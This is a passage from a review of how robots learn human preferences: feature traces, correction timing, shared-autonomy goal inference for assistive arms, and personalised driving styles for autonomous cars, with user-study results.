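FERL assumes that the feature's value, φ, falls steadily along each trace, so every earlier position should rank above every later one. A neural network learns a φ that makes these rankings likely under the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses φ in place of the reward and allows for people's errors. A trace with 39 positions, the average in one experiment, provides 741 comparisons. Ten such traces provide 7,410, and another 90 come from treating all starting points as equally high in the feature and all end points as equally low. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the push it could not explain.

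In a test on a real robot arm, an expert taught FERL one missing feature in each of three tasks. The resulting rewards were closer to the true rewards than those a neural network learned from demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This held for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more positions than the traces.

Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 people dragged the arm with a cursor. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught had much lower error than untrained networks and did not differ significantly from those taught by experts (p = 0.096). Rewards built on the participants' features also performed better than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

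However, the participants had an easier task than real users would. The experimenters told them which feature to teach, and an expert's corrections taught the robot how to weigh it against the others. Bobu and colleagues add that people might not know how to give traces for something as abstract as comfort. Their networks also picked up accidental correlations when trained on positions and orientations together, so the researchers used only one or the other, a choice that requires knowing something about the missing feature in advance.

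People can also use traces before the robot has made any mistakes. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a version in which a person teaches the features one at a time and then demonstrates the task to show how they combine.

Somebody who cannot trace a feature may still recognise when two movements are alike. *SIRL* (2023) uses such similarity judgements to learn a representation in which similar trajectories lie close together. In one example, the robot held the cup on its side and stayed far from a laptop. The method matched this trajectory with others that did both but differed in other ways. One advantage is that two people who disagree about which trajectory is better may still agree about whether the trajectories are alike. But similarity judgements do not show which trajectory is better, so the robot needs further input to learn the weights.

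### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Feature traces can be ambiguous too. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* introduces FERRET, a method that lets the person move the laptop instead of the arm. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the robot's motion has not changed, only the object that moved can explain the improvement.

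The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. With traces made by moving the arm, neither FERL nor any version of FERRET learned which object mattered. With traces made by moving the laptop, one version of FERRET came close to the correct feature. It received hand-designed inputs for each object, such as the object's type and position relative to the gripper. Two other versions, which had to work out the relationships between objects themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area. FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

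The versions that worked out relationships themselves did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. They learned to apply almost no penalty when the cup was closed. FERL treated open and closed cups the same because its inputs do not include whether a cup is open. FERRET relies on attributes specified by hand, so it too cannot learn a preference that depends on an attribute left out.

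The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have yet to run a user study. They favour collecting traces in extended reality, where people can swap a full cup for an empty one and a virtual robot cannot break anything. It is unclear how often people would move their belongings rather than push the arm.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

A robot can also learn what a person wants from when they intervene and when they leave it alone. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, give the example of an expert who supervises a self-driving rally car and takes over when it starts to skid off the track. Their method treats the car's driving as good enough while the expert leaves it alone, and as bad when the expert takes over. It treats the expert's driving as a nearly optimal way to recover. Each judgement limits the values the robot can assign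 to its actions.

An earlier method, HG-DAgger, also let the expert decide when to take over, but it learned only from the periods when the expert was driving. Spencer and colleagues' method also learned from the periods when the car drove itself, so it could learn to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute of driving. The expert still had to watch the car the rest of the time. The method trains the car only to drive well enough that the expert doesn't need to intervene, which may fall short of the best driving possible.

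Leaving a robot alone does not always signal approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that people often failed to correct an incompetent robot arm when it needed help. Wang and Fitzgerald describe MILE, a method developed by Korkmaz and Bıyık, as learning both what the person would prefer and what they expect the robot to do. In this model, an intervention becomes more likely when the preferred behaviour is better than the expected behaviour by more than some threshold. Someone might therefore leave an arm alone while it heads for the wrong place because they expect it to turn.

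*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* studied what prompts people to intervene, using recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that sorted shapes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the timing of corrections from seven measures of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal and how easily an observer could infer that goal. This network predicted corrections better than one given only the motion's efficiency, which noisily rational models usually assume is what people respond to. Leaving out the arm's distance from the goal mostly improved predictions, so people may pay more attention to how the arm is moving than to how far it has left to go.

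The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out, early in the correction, where the person wants the object to go. At that stage, the robot had to guess the goal from where the person grasped the gripper and which way they began to move it. Taking into account when the person intervened made these guesses more accurate for corrections in the first 90% of the arm's motion, but less accurate when later corrections were included. Timing didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very near the goal.

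Wang and Fitzgerald studied how a person's opinion of the robot might change before they intervene. One hypothesis is that the perceived value of the motion falls steadily until the person intervenes. Another is that the robot seems to do well at first, so perceived value rises to a peak and then drops. Each hypothesis provides comparisons between earlier and later moments, from which a neural network can learn a value function. The time of the peak is unknown, so the method alternates between estimating it and refitting the value function.

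The researchers used 876 corrections to compare both hypotheses with learning from what happened after the intervention. Lower numbers in the table are better. The goal error measures how far the robot's beliefs were from the true goal, and the forecast error is the average error in predicting how soon the person would intervene.

| Source of the comparisons | Goal error | Forecast error (seconds) |
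|---|---|---|
| Before: value falls steadily | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before: value peaks, then drops | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| After: corrected and planned motions, compared as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| After: the same motions, compared at matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 |

Assuming a steady fall gave better results on both tasks than assuming a peak and drop. This does not show that people's opinions fall steadily, because the researchers judged the hypotheses by their predictions and did not ask participants what they thought as the arm moved. Under the peak hypothesis, comparing neighbouring moments worked better for inferring the goal than comparing all pairs of moments, and it worked somewhat better under the steady-fall hypothesis too. An intervention may therefore reveal more about whether the motion has just become worse than about how the person would rank the earlier moments.

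The order of events also matters. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the learned values in time, forecasts became significantly worse for five of the six methods they tested. The exception was the method that compares corrected and planned motions at matched points and learns nothing from the period before the intervention.

A robot can combine both kinds of evidence by learning one value function from the period before the intervention and another from the correction. The combination was among the best methods on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. It beat a version of MILE on both tasks, but Wang and Fitzgerald had adapted MILE to learn values instead of policies, so the comparison did not directly test the original method.

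Forecasting corrections could let a robot change course before anyone has to touch it. But Wang and Fitzgerald's forecaster had two advantages that a working robot would lack. It used values calculated for the true goal, and because every motion in the test ended in a correction, it had to predict only when the person would intervene, not whether they would.

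## Inferring a person's goal while sharing control

Some people steer a robot throughout a task, rather than stepping in to correct it while it works by itself, and need help because the steering is hard. In shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's assistance jointly determine the motion. Someone steering an arm across a table may want the cup or the bowl, so the robot has to work out which one and decide how much to help. Even if the robot knows the goal, the person may prefer to do the reaching themselves. A robot that is unsure of the goal may still be able to help if the cup and the bowl lie in roughly the same direction.

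A robot's hand needs six kinds of movement to reach any position at any angle, three for position and three for orientation. An ordinary joystick controls two at a time. Assistive arms therefore divide the movements into modes, with a button to switch between them. The joystick might slide the hand across the table in one mode, raise and turn it in a second, and tilt it in a third, so even a simple reach can involve a lot of switching.

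Many of the people who need such an arm cannot use their hands, and steer with a mouth-operated joystick or by sipping and puffing on a tube. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.8 million Americans needed help to eat in 2010 because of a disability. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had access to an arm with no autonomous features. He estimated that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The researchers' robot, which carried out the movements itself, averaged a minute and a half.

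### Reading the goal from the joystick

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, infer the goal with the noisily rational model, using costs instead of rewards. Let V be the lowest possible cost of reaching goal g from the present position. Let Q(u) be the cost if the person first makes the joystick input u and then continues as well as possible. The probability of the input is then

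P(u | g) = exp(−(Q(u) − V))

so an input becomes less likely the more it costs compared with the best input for that goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the previous probability of each goal by this number and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the cup and the bowl are equally likely to be the goal at first. The person's first input has a cost 0.2 higher than the best input for reaching the cup and 1.6 higher than the best input for reaching the bowl. The formula gives 0.82 for the cup and 0.20 for the bowl, so the probability that the goal is the cup is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.20), or 80%. A second input with the same cost differences raises it to 94%.

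Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost function by hand. The cost at each moment is constant while the robot's hand is far from the target and falls as the hand gets closer. They chose this shape because they had noticed people move fast until they are near an object, then slow down to line up with it. With this cost function, lingering near an object raises the probability that it is the goal.

The robot must infer the goal from the person's inputs alone, not from the arm's motion. Many methods take a shortcut by comparing where the arm started with where it is now. This works if only the person moved the arm, but an assisting robot moves it too. Suppose the person lets go of the joystick after the first input, when the probability that they want the cup is 80%, and the robot starts moving towards the cup. If the robot treats its own motion as further input from the person, the probability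 rises to 94% and then to 98%, although the person has done nothing more. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback by multiplying only the probabilities of the person's actual inputs.

### Helping before the goal is certain

The simplest way to use the inferred goal is to predict it first and then mix the person's command with the robot's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, call this policy blending:

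action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the person's command, P is what the robot would do to reach the predicted goal, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot has taken over). Many older schemes are special cases. For example, if a robot takes over when it gets close to an object, α jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

How α should vary depends on how hard the task is and how often the robot is wrong. In an earlier study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), eight students steered a robot by moving their own arms in front of a sensor. The robot's confidence rose as it approached the object it predicted they wanted. In a timid mode, its share of control grew with confidence but never reached 1, and in an aggressive mode it took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum. All the students favoured the aggressive mode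 when the task was hard and the robot had predicted the right object, but they clearly preferred the timid mode when it had predicted the wrong one. They were split on easy tasks where the robot was right, and some accepted a slightly slower time to feel in control. After seeing the robot make mistakes, students also said they could not tell from its motion whether it was right. Other researchers address this problem with displays and motions that reveal the inferred goal.

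Blending has two weaknesses, according to Javdani and colleagues. First, the average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the person steers to the left of a vase and the robot steers to the right, the average goes into the vase. Second, the robot does not help until it is confident about the person's goal, which may be too late to be useful.

Their alternative treats the task as a POMDP in which the goal is the hidden part of the state. Because an exact solution is out of reach, they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. The robot calculates what each of its possible actions would cost for each goal, and chooses the action with the lowest average, weighting each goal by its probability:

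expected cost of action a = Σ P(g) × Q(a; g), summed over the goals g

Suppose that moving straight ahead leaves a remaining cost of 5 whichever object the person wants, while turning towards the cup leaves 4 if they want the cup and 7 if they want the bowl. When the two goals are equally likely, turning has an expected cost of 5.5, so the robot moves straight ahead and makes progress towards both. When the probability that the person wants the cup is 80%, the expected cost of turning falls to 4.6, so the robot turns. If the robot's hand is directly between the two objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot has to wait for the person.

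Hindsight optimisation is faster than solving the full problem, but the robot doesn't deliberately gather information about the person's goal, because it evaluates each action as though it will learn the goal at the next moment. Bajcsy and colleagues made the same simplification for pushes. A robot that solved the full problem might first move to a spot where a person who wanted the cup would steer one way and a person who wanted the bowl would steer the other. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the person is steering anyway, which gives the robot information without it having to ask. They also cite evidence that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. But their argument assumes that people keep steering, and good assistance gives them a reason to steer less.

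### Speed and the feeling of control

Javdani and colleagues compared the two approaches with ten people experienced in robotics, who steered an arm with two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Participants grasped the objects faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimisation than with blending, and they knew it was faster. But they felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007), and one said of hindsight optimisation, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". When asked which method they preferred, participants leaned towards blending. Their average answer was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 no preference and 7 hindsight optimisation, although this was not statistically significant.

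In the recordings, some participants who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot control most of the movement and steered only enough to show which object they wanted. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot, which inferred their goal but not their preferred path. Their steering suggests that the robot's hand-written cost function did not match how they wanted to reach the object.

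In the second study, which used a harder task, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering unaided, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Participants succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.0498) or unaided steering (p = 0.021), and were faster than with either (p < 0.001). Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes with hindsight optimisation. This time participants also ranked it above blending (p = 0.006), though they again felt less in control.

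Blending was not significantly faster than steering unaided, because the help came too late. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which people had to do at the start, whichever bite they wanted. For 69% of the time, the blending robot was not confident enough to help, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold.

The two studies are consistent with the earlier finding that people welcome strong assistance when a task is hard and the robot is right. They do not show that difficulty was the cause, because the participants, robots and controls also differed between the studies. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but participants on average ranked it below unaided steering, a difference that was not statistically significant. The autonomous robot chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".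 The low ranking may therefore reflect that participants wanted to choose the bite more than that they wanted to steer.

Hindsight optimisation can also help when the person and the robot move separately. In a third study, 28 participants tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them, and they could not work on the same box at once. People spent less time in collision with the robot, and less time idle, when it kept updating its guess about their next box than when it made one guess and stuck to it. The results for total time were mixed, partly because a robot that commits to one box can use a better motion planner.

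People can receive more help without feeling less in control. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) continuously adjusts the robot's share of control using the entropy of its beliefs about six known goals. The entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, is the weight on following the person's commands, and the remaining weight goes to approaching the likely goals. The weight on the person's commands is 1 when two goals are equally likely, 0.72 when one reaches 80%, and 0.32 when it reaches 94%. The robot infers the goal from where the person looks and how they steer.

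Twenty people used this method to pick items from a crowded container and took an average of 4.4 seconds per item. They took 11.2 seconds with a robot that left the steering to them until it was close to the object. They rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the faster method and 5.80 with the slower one, but the difference was not significant. The slower robot was given the target item, so the faster method's advantage did not come from better guessing. Participants had practised each method until they were comfortable with it, and the item they wanted was always one of the six in the robot's set of possible targets.

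### Is more autonomy better?

Most of these participants could have picked up the cup or the food with their own hands. How much a robot should do by itself matters more to people who cannot, and the evidence from them is mixed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a robot feed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In the low-autonomy mode, the person chose how the fork should enter the fruit, how it should approach their mouth and when. In the other modes, the robot made one of these three decisions, sometimes with a deliberate error. Participants had no significant preference between the modes, and neither did eight other people who watched videos of them. Handing over a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. However, the six participants with the most limited movement gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy than the other four (p < 0.03). One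 of the six, who has quadriplegia, said, "I didn't like having it do step by step", but still wanted to control the speed.

The study is sometimes a poor guide to choosing between autonomy and steering, because the robot carried out every movement even in the low-autonomy mode. It compared robots that ask more questions with robots that ask fewer. It had ten participants, so it could also have missed a moderate preference.

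Nanavati and colleagues argue that people need to be able to change a robot's level of autonomy while using it. They designed a feeding robot with two community researchers who have quadriplegia, then tested it with one of them and five other users in a cafeteria, offices and a conference room. That researcher then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He could pause it at any time, send it back a step or steer it himself.

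The man fed himself with the robot at all ten meals, although it picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself at only five of them. When poor lighting stopped the robot from finding his face reliably, he steered the fork to his mouth. This took many separate movements until he thought of changing the arm's resting position so that one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork to him. When the robot kept missing the food, he let it move the fork above the bite, paused it and steered the rest of the way. He called eating this way "weirdly empowering", even though it was slow. But when the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's model of nearby obstacles, he told them to automate it. Controlling the robot also took enough attention that he could not work while eating, though he could watch television.

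Another home study, *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), measured where assistance saves time. The researchers spent twelve days with a man who has a spinal injury in his neck, classified as complete, and no movement or sensation below it. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his wrists, and a program translated them into commands for a wheeled robot with an arm. (A second person with quadriplegia helped test the gesture recognition but did not use the robot at home.) When the robot drove to another room, it followed its planned route only while he signalled "forward", and if he turned against the plan, the robot followed his command instead.

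Fetching a drink from the kitchen took the participant 738 seconds on one unaided trip and an average of 517 seconds on two assisted trips. He was sometimes as fast without help when the object was nearby and in plain view. When he wanted to put a lid on a cup, the robot mistook the cup for the lid, which contributed to a delay of 1.25 minutes. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers introduced the assistance late in the study, while his unaided times on a daily drinking task were falling by about 33 seconds a day.

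People may care less about how autonomous a robot is than about who decides what it does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of their surroundings, with robots at four levels of autonomy. The ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party programmed or operated it. Users largely kept their sense of agency when they programmed the robot themselves, even though it then acted autonomously. People wanted significantly more control when the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

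This distinction explains some of the disagreement. The man in Nanavati and colleagues' study was content to let the robot move by itself as long as he could choose the food and take over. Full autonomy in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study allowed neither. The distinction does not explain the grasping study, where people chose the object themselves and many still disliked the robot's contribution to the movement. For a person who can steer well, that contribution may feel like interference even when it saves time.

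### When the goal is not on the list

Assistance hinders the person if they want something the robot has not considered. Suppose the robot knows about the cup and the bowl, but the person is reaching for a spoon. Their first input has a cost 3 higher than the best input for the cup and 5 higher than the best for the bowl. Both goals explain the input badly, with values of 0.05 and 0.007. But Bayes' rule rescales these values to add up to one, which gives the cup a probability of 88%, and a second such input raises it to 98%. The robot becomes confident in the wrong goal because it compares the goals only with each other. Hindsight optimisation has the same problem because it uses the same probabilities.

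Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, address this with a method called CASA. It estimates β, the rationality parameter, separately for each goal, much as Bobu and colleagues did to detect missing features:

β = tk / (2 × extra cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action. The extra cost is the cost of the person's path so far, plus the best way to finish it, minus the cost of the best path from the start. Zurek and colleagues used a version that also adds a constant to the extra cost. The person's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, or 100% if β is below 1. For an arm with seven joints after ten time steps, an extra cost of 7 gives a β of 5 and leaves the person 20% of the control. An extra cost of 70 gives a β of 0.5 and leaves the person full control.

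If β is low for every goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them by inverse reinforcement learning and adds it to its list of goals. The robot stores each goal as a cost function, so the list can include skills such as pouring as well as places to reach.

Eleven people tested CASA by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, CASA performed about as well as ordinary blending. When it did not, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with CASA than with blending, which pulled them towards a goal they did not want. At this stage CASA was no better than steering unaided, which is the best that handing back control can achieve. After five demonstrations of pouring, people needed less effort to pour with CASA than unaided. For the simpler task of reaching a new place, learning reduced the effort but not the error.

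Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a user who moves very erratically toward a familiar goal may look like someone with a new goal. This could be a serious weakness in an assistive robot, since people with poor control of their movements would lose help when they most need it.

A robot can also start with a wider range of goals. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, to interpret a person's steering in context. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the pot is the likelier goal even if the laptop is closer. The model first lists actions that make sense in the scene, such as pouring into the pot, then picks one based on recent images and movements of the robot. CASPER runs this second step several times in parallel and makes no suggestion unless enough of the answers agree. If they do, it asks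 the person to confirm the action, then carries it out by itself.

Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER to steer a mobile robot through three household tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed within the time limit:

| Form of assistance | Shelf | Toy | Door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 83.3 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| None (unaided) | 75.0 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
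| Bayesian inference | 44.4 | 33.3 | 57.1 | 45.0 |
| Nearest object | 8.3 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 40.3 |

Both rival forms of assistance did worse on average than no assistance, which shows how much wrong guesses can hurt performance. The rival methods could choose only the object, so Liu and colleagues let CASPER choose the kind of action for them. The tasks also suited CASPER, because every step offered several plausible actions that common sense could help to tell apart. CASPER's check for agreement filters out guesses that vary from run to run, but would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. CASPER can recognise many goals, but it can act only on those covered by its fixed library of skills.

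In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let both the goals and the skills change during the task. They use a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping weighted guesses, called particles, and replacing them as evidence arrives. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". A language model proposes goals in many independent runs, using a description of the scene and what has happened so far. The robot groups proposals that mean the same thing and stops collecting them when at most 5% have come up only once. A goal's starting weight is its share of the proposals. Once the person has opened the oven, new proposals might include putting food in it.

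Between proposals, the robot updates the weights by Bayes' rule, favouring goals whose assistance points the same way as the joystick. It caps each weight at 95% so that it never rules out the alternatives. If the person's steering fits none of the goals, the robot returns full control to them and reports to the language model that its proposals failed. Otherwise, it starts to help when a goal's weight passes 80%, but takes only a tenth of the control, so the person can always overrule it. The language model also writes the code for each skill, and rewrites it using recordings of how the person did the task.

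Twelve people compared this method with unaided steering, CASPER and another form of assistance. Eleven preferred this method, and the other preferred to steer unaided. With the method, they succeeded about as often and took about as long as when steering unaided, but they spent less of that time steering. On tasks for which the robot had no skills, people had to steer the whole way on the first attempt, but by the third attempt they succeeded every time.

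CASPER did much worse here than in its own study. It often guessed the wrong goal, and users complained that it kept interrupting them. The two studies used different tasks and different underlying models, and in each, the researchers tested their own method against a rival's. Neither study reports testing with people who have motor impairments, so neither result reliably shows how much a language or vision-language model would help them.

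### Assistance without an explicit goal

Other methods don't use a list of goals. Fu and colleagues describe copilots that use reinforcement learning to correct a person's commands so that they earn more reward. Others use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of their training data. Trained on experts' actions, such a model can shift a clumsy command towards something an expert might do while keeping the person's general direction.

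A robot that doesn't rely on a list of possible goals can't mistake an unlisted goal for a listed one. But its assistance depends on the actions in the training data, so it may fail on unfamiliar tasks, and it does not plan across a series of steps. SAPS, the third form of assistance in Fu and colleagues' study, was of this general kind. It blended the person's commands with those of a large pretrained control policy, and participants told it aloud what they wanted to do. Eight of the 12 participants still ranked it last, and users said it often resisted their inputs.

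## Driving style and what passengers prefer

A passenger in a self-driving car usually names the destination, so the car doesn't have to infer the goal as an assistive arm does, but it still has to learn how the passenger wants to travel. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* describes automated driving style as the pattern of control that occupants notice, including speed, acceleration, following distance, lane changes and overtaking. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also matters because it makes a ride feel rough. These features often conflict. For example, overtaking a slow lorry saves time but adds sideways acceleration.

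Feature weights can express how a person makes such trade-offs. Suppose a car is following a lorry and would take g seconds to cover the distance between them. A simple reward for this gap is

R = −θ₁g − θ₂/g

The first term penalises a long gap, which encourages other cars to cut in, and the second penalises a short one. The reward is highest when g = √(θ₂/θ₁). A passenger with θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 therefore wants a gap of one second, and one with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 4 wants two seconds.

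Safety and traffic law constrain this choice, whatever the passenger prefers. If the car must keep a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, the first passenger gets 1.5 seconds even if they would like to be closer, and the second still gets two seconds.

### Learning style from a person's driving

Inverse reinforcement learning can find the weights from the owner's driving. If the owner keeps a two-second gap where the current weights predict one second, the program raises θ₂ relative to θ₁ until the predicted and observed features match. Abbeel and Ng produced their simulated driving styles with this kind of matching. One of those styles was to hit other cars, so safety limits have to stay outside the part of the system that learns.

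*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) describes how later researchers extended the approach. Levine and Koltun (2012) learned rewards for three driving styles from demonstrations that only had to be locally optimal, meaning better than small variations on the same drive. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) learned rewards from real highway driving. The rewards for two people produced different average acceleration and jerk, so the method could distinguish the drivers.

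A more recent system can also adjust the style it has learned. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people in a simulator that moves like a car. The network summarises each person's style in three numbers, which it uses to predict their speed, their following distance and when they will change lanes. Separate controllers carry out these choices and keep the following distance safe. The researchers also trained the network to predict each driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which showed how to shift the three numbers to make the car bolder or more cautious. For 24 new drivers, the system matched their speed with 93.6% accuracy and the time gap at which they changed lanes with 80.2% accuracy.

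### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Basu and colleagues tested the premise behind this work with 15 students in a driving simulator, which had a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. Each student drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, the students rode through some of the same traffic situations in their own style, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's style. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded driving, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own awkward handling of the simulator. To compare styles, the researchers scored how defensive each drive was, using features such as following distance and speed at junctions.

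The students preferred styles significantly more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four tasks. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they *believed* was closest to their own. Defensiveness scores for the style they preferred and the style they believed was closest to their own had a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation between the believed style and their actual style was only 0.40. On each task, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving. One complained about a drive that was their own, saying "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

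The students did have some idea of how they drove, since they were wrong less often than the 75% expected from picking one of four styles at random. Their preference for caution also depended on the situation. When a slowing car forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The statistical test treated each student's choices on different tasks as independent data points, which makes the evidence from 15 people look stronger than it is. The students also felt no motion and could choose only among the styles offered.

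A larger study with a moving simulator reached a similar conclusion. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, recruited 42 people in Germany, of whom 32 finished and ten stopped because of motion sickness. They steered along a rural road while the simulator controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. They then rode as passengers with a replay of their own driving and three artificial styles, in dry weather and in rain. The researchers based the passive and sporty styles on the 15th and 85th percentiles of real drivers' behaviour. The passive car cornered gently and moved away from oncoming trucks. Higher scores in the table are better:

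| Style | Comfort (of 10) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Relaxation (of 10) | Trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 8.62 | 3.95 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 7.79 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own driving | 7.06 | 6.96 | 7.05 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 5.60 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored significantly higher than a replay of the participants' own driving on all four measures. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no resemblance. However, the replay reproduced each person's steering exactly, including any clumsiness, and half of the participants had never used a driving simulator. Some of the replay's low score may therefore reflect poor steering rather than an unwelcome style.

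Averages also hide people who want a bolder car. When Schrum and colleagues let their 24 drivers compare an imitation of their own driving with more cautious and more aggressive versions, more than 25% preferred the cautious version and more than 20% the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive car as more competent and trustworthy than the imitation. By contrast, a simulator study by Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, found that both defensive and aggressive drivers prefer a defensive car, as described in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023).

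Vasile and colleagues' own study, on a real motorway near Stuttgart, is the main evidence on the other side. They asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive out as they normally would and back as they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), the two drives averaged 0.38 and 0.36, not a significant difference. The participants then rode the same route in a car that scored about 0.18, with a safety driver who supervised its assistance system and sometimes took over. People whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.83 for those who drove more aggressively than the car.

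These results support imitation less strongly than they first appear to. The two drives may have been alike because people drive by habit and cannot easily demonstrate another style. Basu and colleagues had warned that people can show how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven. The comfort ratings came from different people riding in the same car, and nobody rode in a copy of their own driving. The people whose driving resembled the car's were also the most cautious drivers, who might have liked a defensive car anyway. Of the 42 participants, 26 named the car's style as one they would want, although it was more defensive than most of their own. The style score also counted time spent above the speed limit, which a lawful automated car could not imitate.

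Trust may explain part of the preference for caution. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023), 103 people read short driving scenarios and stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to drive. They wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would, but the difference almost disappeared among those who trusted automated cars most. People might therefore accept less cautious driving as they get used to the technology, though the study did not follow anyone over time, and participants only imagined the speeds.

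Age also complicates imitation. Vasile and colleagues describe an earlier study in which both younger and older people preferred a younger driver's style. Delmas and colleagues attribute this kind of result to aging, which makes older people drive more slowly than they would like to be driven. If so, a car that copied an older owner's driving would treat a limit on their ability as a preference.

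A person's own driving is a reasonable starting point, but most people seem to want a car at least as cautious as they are, and a substantial minority want a less cautious one. Preferences also depend on where and when the drive takes place. Haselberger and colleagues' participants gave the sporty style a comfort score of 6.25 in dry weather and 5.34 in rain, so a car with one fixed set of weights per person would use the wrong style on some rides unless its features accounted for the weather.

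### Asking the passenger to compare drives

Showing people two simulated drives and asking which they would rather ride in avoids the problem with demonstrations. Sadigh and colleagues used this method for driving in 2017, choosing each pair so that the answer would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. Suppose the two passengers from the earlier example are equally likely, and the choice is between gaps of one and two seconds. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the first passenger would pick the longer gap 38% of the time and the second 73%. If the person picks the longer gap, the probability that they are the second passenger rises from 50% to 66%, and a second such answer raises it to 79%. A choice between 1.4 and 1.5 seconds would reveal much less, because both passengers would be nearly indifferent.

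The method needs many questions. Each answer to a two-option question can at best halve the number of candidates, so singling out one set of weights from 1,000 takes at least ten answers, and more if people make mistakes. The person must also watch two drives for each answer. Basu and colleagues' expressway drives took about four minutes per style, so ten comparisons at that length would take 80 minutes. Short clips are quicker, but people watching a screen can't feel acceleration or jerk, which are a large part of what passengers react to.

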